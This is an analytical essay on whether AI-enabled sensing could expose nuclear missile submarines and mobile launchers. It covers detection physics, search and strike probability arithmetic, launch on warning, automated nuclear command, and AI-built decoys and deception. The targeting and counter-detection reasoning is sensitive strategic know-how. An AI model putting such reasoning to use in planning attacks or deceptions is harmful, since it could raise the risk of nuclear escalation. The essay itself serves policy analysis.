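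Submarines have become much quieter while the sea has become noisier. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. A Chinese navy study that Stefanick cites estimated how far away American equipment could detect a slow submarine near the Miyako Strait, one of the main exits from China's coastal waters to the Pacific. The estimated range was 1 to 6 km for hydrophones towed behind a ship and 5 to 63 km for a large seabed array. The strait is about 250 km wide.

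These distances vary a great deal with conditions. In the deep part of the South China Sea, background noise can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. East of Hainan, a small change in direction can change how much sound is lost along the way by 20 to 30 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000. Noise in the Barents Sea has recently been rising about tenfold per decade as shipping grows. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) models how warming seas affect sound and finds that detection ranges will shrink in most of the areas it examines.

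A navy can also use active sonar, sending out pulses of sound and listening for echoes, which works even against a silent submarine. But the submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo, so it has time to leave. Active sonar suits a navy guarding its own waters, where it doesn't need to hide. China and Russia are building seabed sensors for this purpose. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026) describes China as partway through arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War.

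### Magnetism, wakes and lasers

A steel submarine distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and aircraft can detect this at about 1 km. The effect falls with the cube of the distance, so detecting it at 6 km requires a sensor 216 times as sensitive. Some researchers claim that new quantum sensors can reach that range. But 6 km is still a short distance in an ocean, and Stefanick thinks a sensor that sensitive would be easy to fool.

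A moving submarine leaves turbulence and slight temperature changes behind it, which can spread upward and alter the surface enough for a radar satellite to detect. American and Soviet scientists worked on this detection method for decades. Recent Chinese simulations match public American results in showing that the chance of detection drops sharply if the submarine is slow or deep, or if the wind is strong. Missile submarines on patrol are both slow and deep. Stefanick finds no evidence that radar can detect them reliably without many false alarms.

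Lasers can penetrate some distance into clear water, so a satellite could use one to look for submarines. A satellite in low orbit covers about 7 km every second, so placing three pulses on a hull 10 metres wide takes about 2,000 pulses a second. In one published model, each pulse needs at least roughly one joule, which means the laser needs about 2 kilowatts. Any other object 10 metres across would produce a false contact. Clouds also block the beam, and they cover the Taiwan Strait between 50 and nearly 80 percent of the time.

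Pimpale is more optimistic about all of these methods, partly because an attacker can choose when to strike. A state planning a surprise attack could wait for clear weather over every patrol area. The submarines would still have to be within about 200 metres of the surface, which is Pimpale's estimate of how deep present lasers can detect them.

### How long a search takes

Stefanick models a hunt in a bastion, with assumptions that favour the hunter. Five missile submarines patrol an area of 3 million square kilometres. Each keeps to its own fifth of the area, and the hunter knows the boundaries. Ten attack submarines, two in each fifth, search at 10 km/h without interference and detect any target within 10 km.

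1. Each searcher sweeps a strip 20 km wide, or 200 square kilometres an hour. Two of them cover their 600,000 square kilometres in 1,500 hours, which is about 63 days.
2. If the targets stood still, the hunter would have found all five by then.
3. A moving target can wander into water that the searchers have already covered. The chance of having found it after t days is then about 1 − e^(−t/63), which reaches 95 percent only after about 180 days.
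4. The chance of finding all five is lower. It is about 77 percent after 180 days and 10 percent after 60.

The US Navy had about 50 attack submarines in 2022, down from 96 in 1985. Searching the Russian and Chinese bastions at once on this scale would take 20 of them, during a war in which they would also be needed for many other missions. American missile submarines patrol an area roughly ten times as large, so finding them would take about ten times as long.

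The defender can also search for the attack submarines hunting its missile submarines. If its sensors find an attack submarine at three times the rate at which that submarine finds its target, the odds are three to one that the defender finds the attack submarine first. A missile submarine can improve those odds by leading a possible pursuer past friendly hydrophones.

Some writers hope to replace attack submarines with cheap underwater drones. Stefanick calculates that if each drone could signal to another 10 km away, about 100,000 would be needed to trail a submarine in relay across 10 million square kilometres of ocean. Longer-lasting batteries wouldn't reduce that number much, because it depends on how far the drones can communicate without giving themselves away.

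Trailing a submarine from its home port avoids the need to search for it. Stefanick considers this the most plausible way to threaten Chinese or Russian boats, although the trailing would have to start in peacetime and continue indefinitely.

### What AI adds to sonar

Sonar software must classify faint patterns as submarines or ocean noise many thousands of times an hour. If operators make it more sensitive, it misses fewer submarines but raises more false alarms. AI can improve this trade-off by learning what submarines and ocean noise sound like, and by combining reports from several sensors.

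*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examines quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. It finds that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and that it does so gradually. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

A gradual improvement could still matter in a long war. If AI doubled the detection range in Stefanick's example to 20 km, the search would take half as long, and the chance of finding all five submarines within 60 days would rise from about 10 percent to nearly 50 percent. The longer range would be of almost no help in a sudden strike, because the chance of having found a particular submarine after one day would be about 3 percent.

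Stefanick gives several reasons to expect limits on AI's ability to find submarines. Published tests show that neural networks, like older methods, get worse as the signal becomes weaker relative to the noise. The networks work best when combined with knowledge of ocean physics. A navy can collect far more training data in its own waters than in a rival's, so AI may help the defender more. When false alarms become too dense, the software that joins detections into tracks can fail even with unlimited computing power. This last limit matters most for AI because no amount of analysis can recover a signal that the sensor didn't record clearly enough.

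His article appeared in early 2025, but the Pentagon had cleared the text a year earlier, so it doesn't reflect recent progress in AI. Sanchez wrote more than a year later and reached much the same conclusion.

Other researchers expect submarines to become easier to find. *Transparent Oceans?* (Roger Bradbury and others, 2020), an Australian study, looked 30 years ahead and found that the advantages of missile submarines are "likely to evaporate", as ANU's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) summarised it. An article from City St George's, a university in London, suggests that the oceans could become transparent to sensors by the 2030s. Asia Times reports that Chinese articles claim an AI system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research centre,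 respond that this would take many layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on how the target sounds.

Sea trials against modern submarines would be better evidence than any of these forecasts, but navies keep the results secret. Ludvik similarly complained that Lieber and Press had to rely on Cold War data, so they could show how vulnerable submarines had been and might become, but not how vulnerable they were at the time. For now, Stefanick and Sanchez seem more persuasive because they examine the sensors one by one, while the predictions of transparency mostly extrapolate from a trend.

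### Would faster research change the answer?

Pimpale accepts that no country today can find all of another's submarines, and that no single sensor will make it possible. But Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s, either the United States or China might have a large lead in AI that can do most of the work of designing and programming military systems. The leader could then afford enough satellites, drones and sensors to make up for the weakness of each, and might have a useful surveillance network in two to four years. The other side would need five to seven years to build a new class of submarine, even with very advanced AI, and its submarines would be exposed in the meantime.

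Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who doubt that AI will end mutual deterrence, point to the physical limits on detection and to countermeasures. Even in an existing submarine, a captain can go deeper, slow down or move under the ice, where neither radar nor lasers reach. Stefanick adds that an ocean-scale surveillance network would be highly visible, so the other side could prepare jamming and deception before the network was finished.

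The same difficulty arises on land, where Pimpale estimates that a government could cover its patrol roads within months of noticing the satellites. Pimpale therefore relies heavily on secrecy, for example by hiding radar functions in a communications network, but admits that it might not last. Pimpale also questions how much AI can speed up manufacturing, which depends on unwritten know-how.

Faster research would probably help more with finding missile launchers on land than submarines at sea. A launcher on an open road reflects plenty of radar energy. Its main protections are the cost of watching every road all the time, which AI could lower, and the defender's chance to build cover. At sea, cheaper satellites wouldn't make a slow submarine 300 metres down disturb the surface any more.

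The larger risk at sea is that research will reveal a way to detect submarines that nobody can use today. Submarine reactors give off neutrinos, particles that pass through water, steel and rock, so a crew cannot block them. Neutrino detectors have usually needed many tons of material, but physicists recently detected reactor neutrinos with a target of only 3 kg. Pimpale hopes that quantum effects could shrink detectors much further, but concedes that this may be physically impossible. Stefanick considers American missile submarines at sea essentially invulnerable now, but still urges the United States to keep testing new sensors in case it has missed a way to find them.

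## How sure must an attacker be, and what does a fearful defender do?

The evidence on trucks and submarines mostly concerns the chance of finding one weapon. A disarming strike has to destroy all of them, or so nearly all that the attacker can accept the retaliation. An attacker would find it much harder to be confident of that, and each additional target lowers the odds.

### The chance of destroying every launcher

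If a state has N launchers with one missile each, and an attack would destroy each launcher with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all of them is p^N. The table gives this chance for four force sizes.

| Launchers | p = 90% | p = 95% | p = 99% | p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
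| 300 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 5% | 74% |

Missile defences can greatly improve the attacker's odds. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher, and its interceptors stop 80 percent of the missiles that survive, there is a 99 percent chance that any given launcher's missile never lands. Against 50 launchers, the interceptors raise the chance that no missile lands from 8 to 61 percent. Daryl Press, Lieber's co-author, thinks this combination of accurate strikes and missile defences is becoming realistic. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023), he expects better radars to let defences "mop up" the few weapons that survive an accurate first strike.

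The formula assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', but many of the attacker's possible failures would affect all the launchers at once. The crews might have a second set of hiding places that they have never used in peacetime. Or the attacker might run one detection model on every image, so a type of camouflage net that hides one launcher from the model would hide the others too.

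Suppose an attacker facing 50 launchers believes p is 0.99, but there is a 5 percent chance that this estimate is wrong for all of them and p is really 0.5. The average number of survivors rises from 0.5 to 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 25, or about 1.7. The chance of complete success falls only from 61 to 57 percent. A planner who looked at that figure alone would hardly notice the difference, even though there is now a 5 percent chance that about 25 missiles survive.

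Better sensors don't help much with this problem. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 in the good case would cut the average number of survivors only from 1.7 to 1.3, because most survivors come from the case in which the attacker's picture is wrong. An attacker would gain more by ruling out that case. Years of practice at tracking the launchers would help, but the attacker can't learn from practice how the crews would behave in a war.

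The same arithmetic explains why small arsenals depend most on ambiguity. A state with 300 launchers is fairly safe even if the attacker knows where they all are and can destroy each with 99 percent probability. A state with 10 launchers is not, so it needs the attacker to doubt that it knows where they all are or how many there are. If the attacker thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the state has launchers it hasn't counted, it can't put its chance of complete success above 80 percent, however good its weapons are.

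### How much doubt is enough?

In the 1990s the political scientist Devin Hagerty called this kind of protection first-strike uncertainty while studying a crisis between India and Pakistan. He argued that deterrence requires only that the attacker have a "seed of doubt" about whether it can destroy every weapon before the victim retaliates. Avery Goldstein made a similar argument about China, Britain and France. In a passage Press quotes, he wrote that a nuclear state need not convince an aggressor that retaliation is certain or even likely, "only that it is possible".

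Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, thinks Goldstein was too optimistic, because a very small chance of retaliation might not deter anyone. He also rejects Lieber and Press's opposite view, from 2006, that the United States could already disarm China, because he thinks they assumed perfect American intelligence. Wu defines first-strike uncertainty as the probability that an attacker will suffer retaliation. He asks how high it has to be to deter an attack, but doesn't give a number. He concludes from the history of how other governments saw China's force that they began to credit China with a deterrent once it had weapons it could deliver, move and hide.

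Wu lists four ways to make retaliation certain rather than merely possible.

- Build so many weapons that some will survive whatever happens.
- Keep at least one very quiet missile submarine at sea at all times.
- Keep missiles in silos ready to fire as soon as sensors detect an attack.
- Keep mobile missiles constantly moving at random.

When he wrote, China had about 240 warheads and did none of these. In peacetime its missile units stayed in underground facilities. If China's leaders saw signs that another state was preparing an attack, the units would drive to hiding places. If ordered to fire, they would then move to launch sites. When crews learned that a satellite was about to pass over, they stopped and covered their vehicles.

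This system had several weak points. The crews could fire only from sites that surveyors had measured in advance, so an attacker that destroyed those sites could prevent the launch of missiles it had never found. China also stored most warheads away from the missiles, so a surprise attack might come before crews had mounted them. Its leaders could have fixed some of this by keeping the force on alert, but Wu believes they cared more about political control of the weapons.

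Wu thinks the arrangement could even be better for stability than openness. Each government knows the defects of its own force but has to assume the worst about its rival's. Each therefore tends to overestimate the other's ability to retaliate, and both hold back. Tracking software that worked would remove the overestimate only for the side that had it.

### Leaders who expect a war anyway

Press describes a disagreement among nuclear experts. Optimists think a small chance of terrible retaliation will stop almost any rational leader. Pessimists reply that deterrence also has to work on an enraged or desperate leader in the middle of a war. For such a leader, the alternative to a strike might not be peace.

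In the 50-missile example, if an attack would destroy each missile with probability 0.95, an average of 2.5 would survive and land. A leader who expects peace thinks no missiles will land without an attack, so attacking looks irrational. But a leader who thinks there is a probability q that the enemy will fire first expects an average of 50q missiles to land if they wait. If every missile that lands does the same harm, attacking looks better once q is above 5 percent.

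A different leader might think that losing one city is about as bad as losing fifty. There is a 92 percent chance that at least one missile survives, so this leader would wait unless q was above 92 percent. The optimists seem to have the second leader in mind and the pessimists the first, and real leaders in a crisis could fall anywhere in between. Better tracking makes both leaders more dangerous. If p rises to 0.99, the first leader's threshold falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, and the second's from 92 percent to about 40 percent.

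Strategists use the term damage limitation for destroying as many enemy weapons as possible to reduce the harm from a nuclear war. The idea outlasted the Soviet Union. Glaser and Fetter (2016) evaluated a damage-limitation strategy for the United States against China, although they expected some readers to see this as an unnecessary return to the Cold War.

According to Press, many academic theorists hold the optimistic view, but nearly all nuclear states have rejected it for their own forces and tried to make retaliation certain. China was the exception for decades, but he thinks it no longer is.

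### Why the defender can't know how exposed it is

A defender would like to know p, but the rival has good reasons to hide it. In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) examine when states in a long peacetime competition disclose secret military capabilities. Revealing a capability may impress a rival, but the rival may then find a way to counter it. Green and Long expect disclosure to be more likely when the state could replace the capability with something similar and when the rival would struggle to respond. A state therefore has good reason to hide a unique capability that its rival could easily counter.

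*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) gives one example of hiding a capability and one of revealing another. CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s, was meant to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. The United States kept quiet about it because the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weakness fairly easily. In 1983, the Reagan administration revealed intercepted Soviet radio messages to prove that Moscow was lying about the shooting down of a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways to listen, and new procedures and encryption would have been expensive for Moscow.

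Many AI methods for finding weapons would probably belong with CANOPY WING. Software might detect that a certain fuel truck always leaves a garrison an hour before the launchers do, and the defender could fix that in a week if it found out. A large constellation of radar satellites is different because it is in plain view and can't be countered quickly. The defender therefore knows about the satellites but has to guess what the software can extract from their images.

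A fearful defender learns very little from finding no evidence that its rival can locate its missiles. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival has a secret way to find them, and that the rival would hide such a method successfully 95 percent of the time. If the government finds no sign of the method, the chance that it exists falls only from 20 to about 19 percent. Press calls submarines "fail-deadly" because a breakthrough could expose them without any sign of it.

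Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that a state can advertise what a weapon does while concealing how it works, so it doesn't have to choose between hiding and revealing. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, and Green and Long also recommend the tactic. But this could be the most frightening outcome for a nuclear defender, because the defender would learn that its missiles were exposed but not how to protect them.

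### What a frightened government might do

Suspicion is enough to change a government's behaviour, whether or not the rival's AI works. The most obvious response is to build more weapons. At p = 0.95, going from 10 launchers to 50 cuts the attacker's chance of complete success from 60 to 8 percent. For this reason, Press argues that cutting already small arsenals may now raise the danger of war. But a rival can't easily tell whether new weapons are for retaliation or for attack, and may be tempted to strike before they are ready.

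In a crisis, a government can send its mobile launchers out of their garrisons. If the rival can follow them, this protects them only a little, but still more than staying in a known garrison. However, a state preparing to attack would do the same thing. If China's crews were mounting warheads and driving into the hills, American officers would have to decide whether they were watching a precaution or preparations for an attack, knowing that the launchers would be harder to hit the next day. Press still thinks it is useful to have some forces that a government can alert visibly to show concern, but he admits that alerting them can escalate a crisis.

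Launch on warning means firing missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. A state that can do this no longer has to hide its silos, because they will be empty when the warheads arrive. It relies on its own sensors instead of the rival's ignorance. Commanders must also decide very quickly. If a warning reaches them four minutes after launch, they have about 26 minutes before an intercontinental missile lands, or perhaps 6 if the missile came from a submarine near the coast.

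False alarms are the main danger. In 1983 the Soviet warning system Oko reported an American missile attack, but the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, decided the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) considers how AI would change that officer's job. An AI system might spot launches faster and give leaders more time to think. But engineers would have to train it mostly on simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones, and an officer who had come to trust it might not overrule it.

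A crisis also makes false alarms more believable. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm once every five years on average. In a quiet period, when the chance of attack is 0.1 percent per year, only about 1 alarm in 200 is real. In a month when the chance of attack is 5 percent, about 3 in 4 are real. Officers would be right to take an alarm much more seriously in that month, even though about a quarter of such alarms would still be false.

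If a government also fears that an attack will kill its leaders before they can give an order, it can let lower-ranking commanders fire on their own authority. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) expect that governments might delegate it again if AI-guided drones made assassination easier. They think this would substantially raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Delegation gives more people the ability to start a nuclear war, and some of them would be in isolated posts with poor information.

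### What China has built

China is the best current test of how a government with a vulnerable nuclear force behaves. It had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has about 620 today, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026). Since 2020 it has dug about 320 silos for intercontinental missiles in three desert fields. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China is taking two of Wu's four routes to certain retaliation by building more weapons and preparing silos for launch on warning.

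Satellites can find these silos easily, but destroying them would take many warheads. Press estimates that two American Minuteman warheads would have about a 96 percent chance of destroying a hardened Russian silo. If China's silos are equally hard, an attacker would need 640 warheads to target all 320 this way, and about 13 silos would survive on average. A third warhead per silo would reduce the average number of survivors to two or three, but raise the total to 960 warheads. New START, the treaty with Russia that expired this year, allowed the United States 1,550 deployed warheads.

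Some ambiguity remains even here about which silos are loaded. Erickson (2025), in a digest of the Pentagon's latest report on China's military, reports that more than 100 are. Unless an attacker knew which ones, it would also have to use warheads on the other two thirds, which are empty.

The Pentagon also believes that China is developing what it calls an early-warning counterstrike. According to Erickson, China can detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds and pass on an alert within three to four minutes. In December 2024, China test-fired several such missiles in quick succession, which the Pentagon took as a sign that China could launch rapidly from silos. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* notes that a Chinese government white paper of November 2025 does not confirm that China seeks this capability.

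Other evidence suggests that China isn't yet ready to launch on warning. Kristensen (2026), who tracks nuclear forces for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, estimates that China keeps most of its warheads in storage and may have had only about 34 on missiles in January 2026, though he calls this figure very uncertain. A missile without a warhead is no use for launch on warning. So either China has mounted more warheads than he thinks, or it has built most of a launch-on-warning system that it would switch on only in a crisis. In the second case, China would take the most dangerous steps, such as mounting warheads, during the crisis, which is the worst time to take them.

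Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, argues that China's sensors and command chain are better evidence of its change of doctrine than the number of warheads is. That seems right, because a force that depends on warning can't wait out an attack the way a larger force can.

### Why China is building

Zhang, who draws on Chinese sources, thinks the main motive is fear for the force's survival. China designed its older missiles largely with the Soviet Union in mind and could barely have retaliated against the United States. After 2011 its leaders came to regard the United States as their main adversary, and American missile defences and counterforce weapons then made the old force look inadequate. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) warned that American capabilities could push China to expand its force or adopt a posture such as launch on warning. Both parts of that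 warning now look fairly accurate.

Some American officials and analysts think China has more aggressive aims, whether to reach parity with the United States, coerce its neighbours or prepare for a limited nuclear war. *The 2024 DOD China Military Power Report* (Kristensen, 2024) quotes the Pentagon's broader explanation, that the build-up "almost certainly" stems from China's longer-term view of its competition with the United States. A 2022 paper from Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, combines several of these motives, arguing that China probably wants a secure second strike so that the United States can't coerce it, especially over Taiwan.

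The silos and the warning system fit Zhang's explanation well, since they are expensive ways to make sure some missiles can be launched, but they don't rule out the other explanations. If China became confident that the United States could not disarm it, it might also feel safer using conventional force against Taiwan. Because the silos would serve either purpose, counting them can't show what Chinese leaders intend. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, thinks widening gaps in perception now shape the relationship more than deliberate design does.

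AI can explain at most part of this. According to Zhang, Chinese leaders set the scale of the new force during military reforms in 2015 and 2016, when image-recognition software was still at an early stage. But AI may be giving them reasons to continue. A New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies found that military researchers fear American AI could help find and strike China's missiles (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*). In a 2013 article, however, Wu complained that Western experts often treat anything a Chinese officer publishes as a guide to policy, when it may be only the author's opinion. The studies show that the fear is common among researchers, but not that it influenced the people who order silos.

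### Who would let a machine decide?

Automation goes further than delegation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it found signs of one and could not reach the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Goldstein and Salib imagine a more extreme version that would fire automatically unless it regularly received a coded order not to, so a broken radio could start a war.

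States also have a coercive reason to automate, which follows from Schelling's argument about risks that nobody fully controls. A machine will carry out a programmed threat that a leader might back down from. To test whether people see it this way, Schwartz and Horowitz gave British members of parliament and two samples of the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO, and randomly varied the threat. All three studies found some evidence that automated nuclear threats were more believable or more effective than threats a human would carry out, though the results were inconsistent. Automated threats also made members of the public more willing to raise military spending than a vague threat did, so the tactic could backfire.

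Horowitz expects the temptation to automate nuclear systems to depend mainly on how confident a state is in its second strike, since a confident state has less reason to take risks with AI. American officials have been unenthusiastic about automation, and in 2022 the United States promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks vulnerable states such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, may find automation more attractive.

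Russia fits this pattern less well. It has a large and varied nuclear force, yet it has shown interest in an uncrewed nuclear torpedo and uncrewed bombers. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's weakness in conventional forces, which may lead it to depend on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it means confidence in a second strike can't be the only thing that matters.

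Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence yet to test his argument, because governments have only begun to bring modern AI into nuclear systems. Outsiders also can't see much of what they are doing. In 2026, SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that publishes a yearbook on nuclear forces, listed the extent of AI in nuclear command systems as an area of growing uncertainty. If Horowitz is right, China's nuclear build-up could make risky automation there less likely, since its leaders would have less to fear from a first strike. The United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but North Korea and Pakistan were not part of that agreement.

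## Can AI deception put the fog back?

A government that fears a rival will find its missiles can build more of them, prepare to launch them on warning, or use AI to mislead the rival. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist, a policy researcher at RAND, argues that AI will help the side that hides at least as much as the side that searches. If he is right, most launchers and submarines will stay hidden. But AI deception could also make it harder for a government to tell whether it is under attack.

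### The promise to lift the fog of war

In 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in about 100 hours of ground fighting, using precise weapons and networked sensors. Many officers concluded that commanders would soon see the whole battlefield. General Ronald Fogleman, the chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 1996 that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on Earth. In 2001 Admiral William Owens, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the United States would see "everything of military significance in the combat zone".

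Geist and Blumenthal (2019) wrote in *Military Deception* that two decades of progress in computing had not brought this about. Fogleman's quarter-century is now over. American forces can find far more than they could in 1991, but Iran was still able to hit American troops months after the United States began bombing it in 2026.

According to Insight Turkey's review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Geist traces this hope back to SAGE, a computerised American air-defence network of the 1950s. Forecasts based on it have repeatedly failed, and Geist thinks the failures share a cause that better computers won't remove, though past failures alone don't prove that the next forecast will fail.

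### Geist's argument

*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book for the Arms Control Association, explains the reasoning roughly as follows.

1. Some of the data will be false. An enemy may have planted a report of troop movements, or a faulty sensor may have distorted the record of a missile test.
2. An analyst therefore needs a theory of which data to ignore. The data can't supply it, because any data about reliability may be unreliable too.
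3. Even when the data are good, software has to work out which of many possible arrangements of forces would produce them. As data accumulate, this work can grow faster than computers improve.
4. The defender knows its own forces, so it can test decoys and other countermeasures on them in advance. The attacker has to plan without knowing how the defender will respond.

To illustrate the second step, suppose a spy reports that launchers have moved to the northern hills, and a satellite shows tyre tracks leading there. The tracks seem to confirm the report, but the enemy could control the spy and have made the tracks. The spy's earlier reports were accurate, but an enemy running a false agent would have made sure of that.

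An attacker may still be able to be confident sometimes. Part of the theory is physics, which the enemy can't change. A plywood copy of a 100-ton launcher won't leave the same ruts in a forest road. Evidence from separate sources also helps. In 1961, American analysts had both satellite photographs and a Soviet officer's secrets, and a hoax would have had to fake both. Geist's point seems right, but it shows only that deception can make confidence harder to achieve.

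### How hard is the computation?

Suppose a satellite photographs ten identical trucks at noon and again at 12:20. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the trucks in one picture to those in the other. A computer doesn't have to try them all, because mathematicians published a fast method for this problem in the 1950s.

A third picture raises the number of possible matchings to about 13 trillion. If the software judges each track by all three sightings together, for example by checking whether a truck kept a steady speed, there is no longer a known method guaranteed to find the best answer quickly as the number of trucks grows.

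Computer scientists call such problems NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can solve quickly, where "quickly" means in a time that grows only moderately with the problem's size. A fast method for any NP-hard problem could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. Most researchers believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

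Lin points out that the problem is intractable in the worst case, but real battlefields may rarely produce that case. If the ten trucks are spread over 500 km of country and can drive only 17 km between pictures, most of the 13 trillion matchings are impossible, and the software can rule them out at once. Lin also notes that software can often find a nearly optimal answer with far less computation.

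A nearly optimal answer could still be badly wrong in a disarming strike. Suppose a launcher and a fuel truck of similar size meet at a crossroads and drive off in different directions. A tracking program might score the correct matching and the one that swaps them almost the same, but the second would send the warhead after the fuel truck. An enemy could arrange such meetings on purpose. Geist and Blumenthal expect deception software to exploit the approximations that tracking programs have to use.

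Even so, an attacker that can't tell which of two trucks is the launcher can fire at both. Unless the confusion is widespread, it needs only a few extra warheads to do this. The computational step therefore looks like the weakest part of Geist's case, as it did before the events of October 2026.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

That month OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted a standard assumption about how hard such problems are. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n true-or-false unknowns and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to decide whether any combination of values meets every condition. Trying all the combinations takes about 2^n steps, so each extra unknown doubles the work.

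The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, where c is a fixed number above zero. If c were 0.1, the minimum work would double with every ten extra unknowns. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly 2^(n log log n/√log n) steps. This exponent grows a little more slowly than n, so for large enough puzzles it falls below cn whatever c is. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core of its own algorithm with no human input.

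This matters less than it might seem for Geist's argument, which needs only the weaker assumption that P ≠ NP. That assumption has been neither proved nor disproved. An algorithm can also beat exponential time and still be far too slow to be practical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm only searches exhaustively unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 unknowns and conditions. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a puzzle of that size.

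The result also doesn't carry over to every NP problem. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many unknowns. The same seems to be true of matching trucks. An obvious way to rewrite it uses one unknown for each possible set of three sightings, or 1,000 unknowns for ten trucks. The new algorithm would have to cut the exponent by more than 95 percent just to be as fast as checking all 13 trillion possibilities.

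The refutation does weaken confidence that hard problems will stay hard. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) cites many people's failure to find a fast method as one reason to believe P ≠ NP. People had also failed to beat exponential time on 3-SAT until AI did it. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported that a simpler refutation had appeared by late November. A government would be unwise to let the safety of its missiles depend on a rival never finding a better algorithm.

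If somebody found a fast, practical method for all of these problems, a computer could quickly find the arrangement of forces that best fits the data, but it still couldn't tell whether the data were true. If radar shows twelve identical shapes, and the attacker knows that four are launchers and eight are decoys, there are 495 ways to choose the four. A laptop can list them all, but no computer can tell which is right if the decoys match the launchers in everything the radar measures.

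### What decoys can do

Good decoys therefore work even if computing is free. Suppose a state has 50 launchers and 450 decoys, and an attacker knows where all 500 vehicles are. The attacker can attack all of them or use software to pick out the launchers. For the table, also suppose that the software is equally accurate on launchers and decoys and that its errors are independent.

| Accuracy of the software | Vehicles to attack | Launchers left alone by mistake | Chance that no launcher is left alone |
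|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 500 | 0 | 100% |
| 90% | 90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 54 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 50 | 0.05 | 95% |

At 90 percent accuracy, the software lets the attacker skip 410 targets but leaves about five launchers free to retaliate. An army fighting a conventional war would welcome that result, but a government trying to disarm a nuclear rival would not. At 99.9 percent accuracy, the decoys are nearly useless, so the outcome depends on how closely they resemble real launchers.

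Geist and Blumenthal expect AI to make decoys more convincing. They describe a technique in which one neural network generates fakes while another tries to spot them, and each learns from the other's results. The technique is best known for producing photographs of people who don't exist, but engineers could use it to imitate how a launcher appears to a sensor. The defender can train such a system on complete data about its own vehicles, and can also add false features to the real vehicles so that the rival never collects data on an unaltered one. Lin adds that militaries have adapted to better detection before. When radar exposed bombers, their operators flew lower and used jamming and chaff, strips that reflect radar.

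However, the defender knows much less about the rival's sensors and software than about its own launchers, so a decoy that fools the defender's test system may not fool the rival's. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) examined attempts to hide objects by confusing image-recognition systems. It found that many of these attacks were impractical because they required too much knowledge of the target system, and that older methods were often cheaper and worked better. Combining different kinds of sensor reduced the risk further. These findings support hiding in general but count against some of the more exotic tricks that Geist discusses.

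Both sides in the Ukraine war have used fairly simple deception. In 2022 the Washington Post reported a Ukrainian official's claim that wooden copies of an American rocket launcher had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russia laid car tyres on the wings of its bombers, and an American military technology official said in 2024 that this could stop image-recognition software from identifying an aircraft. *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), a study of the war from the think tank New America, lists AI and commercial sensing among six technologies that create both challenges and opportunities for people who plan deception. An earlier Australian defence paper, *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, described AI's main use in combat over the short to medium term as "find and fool", because AI is excellent at spotting objects in clutter but also easy to trick.

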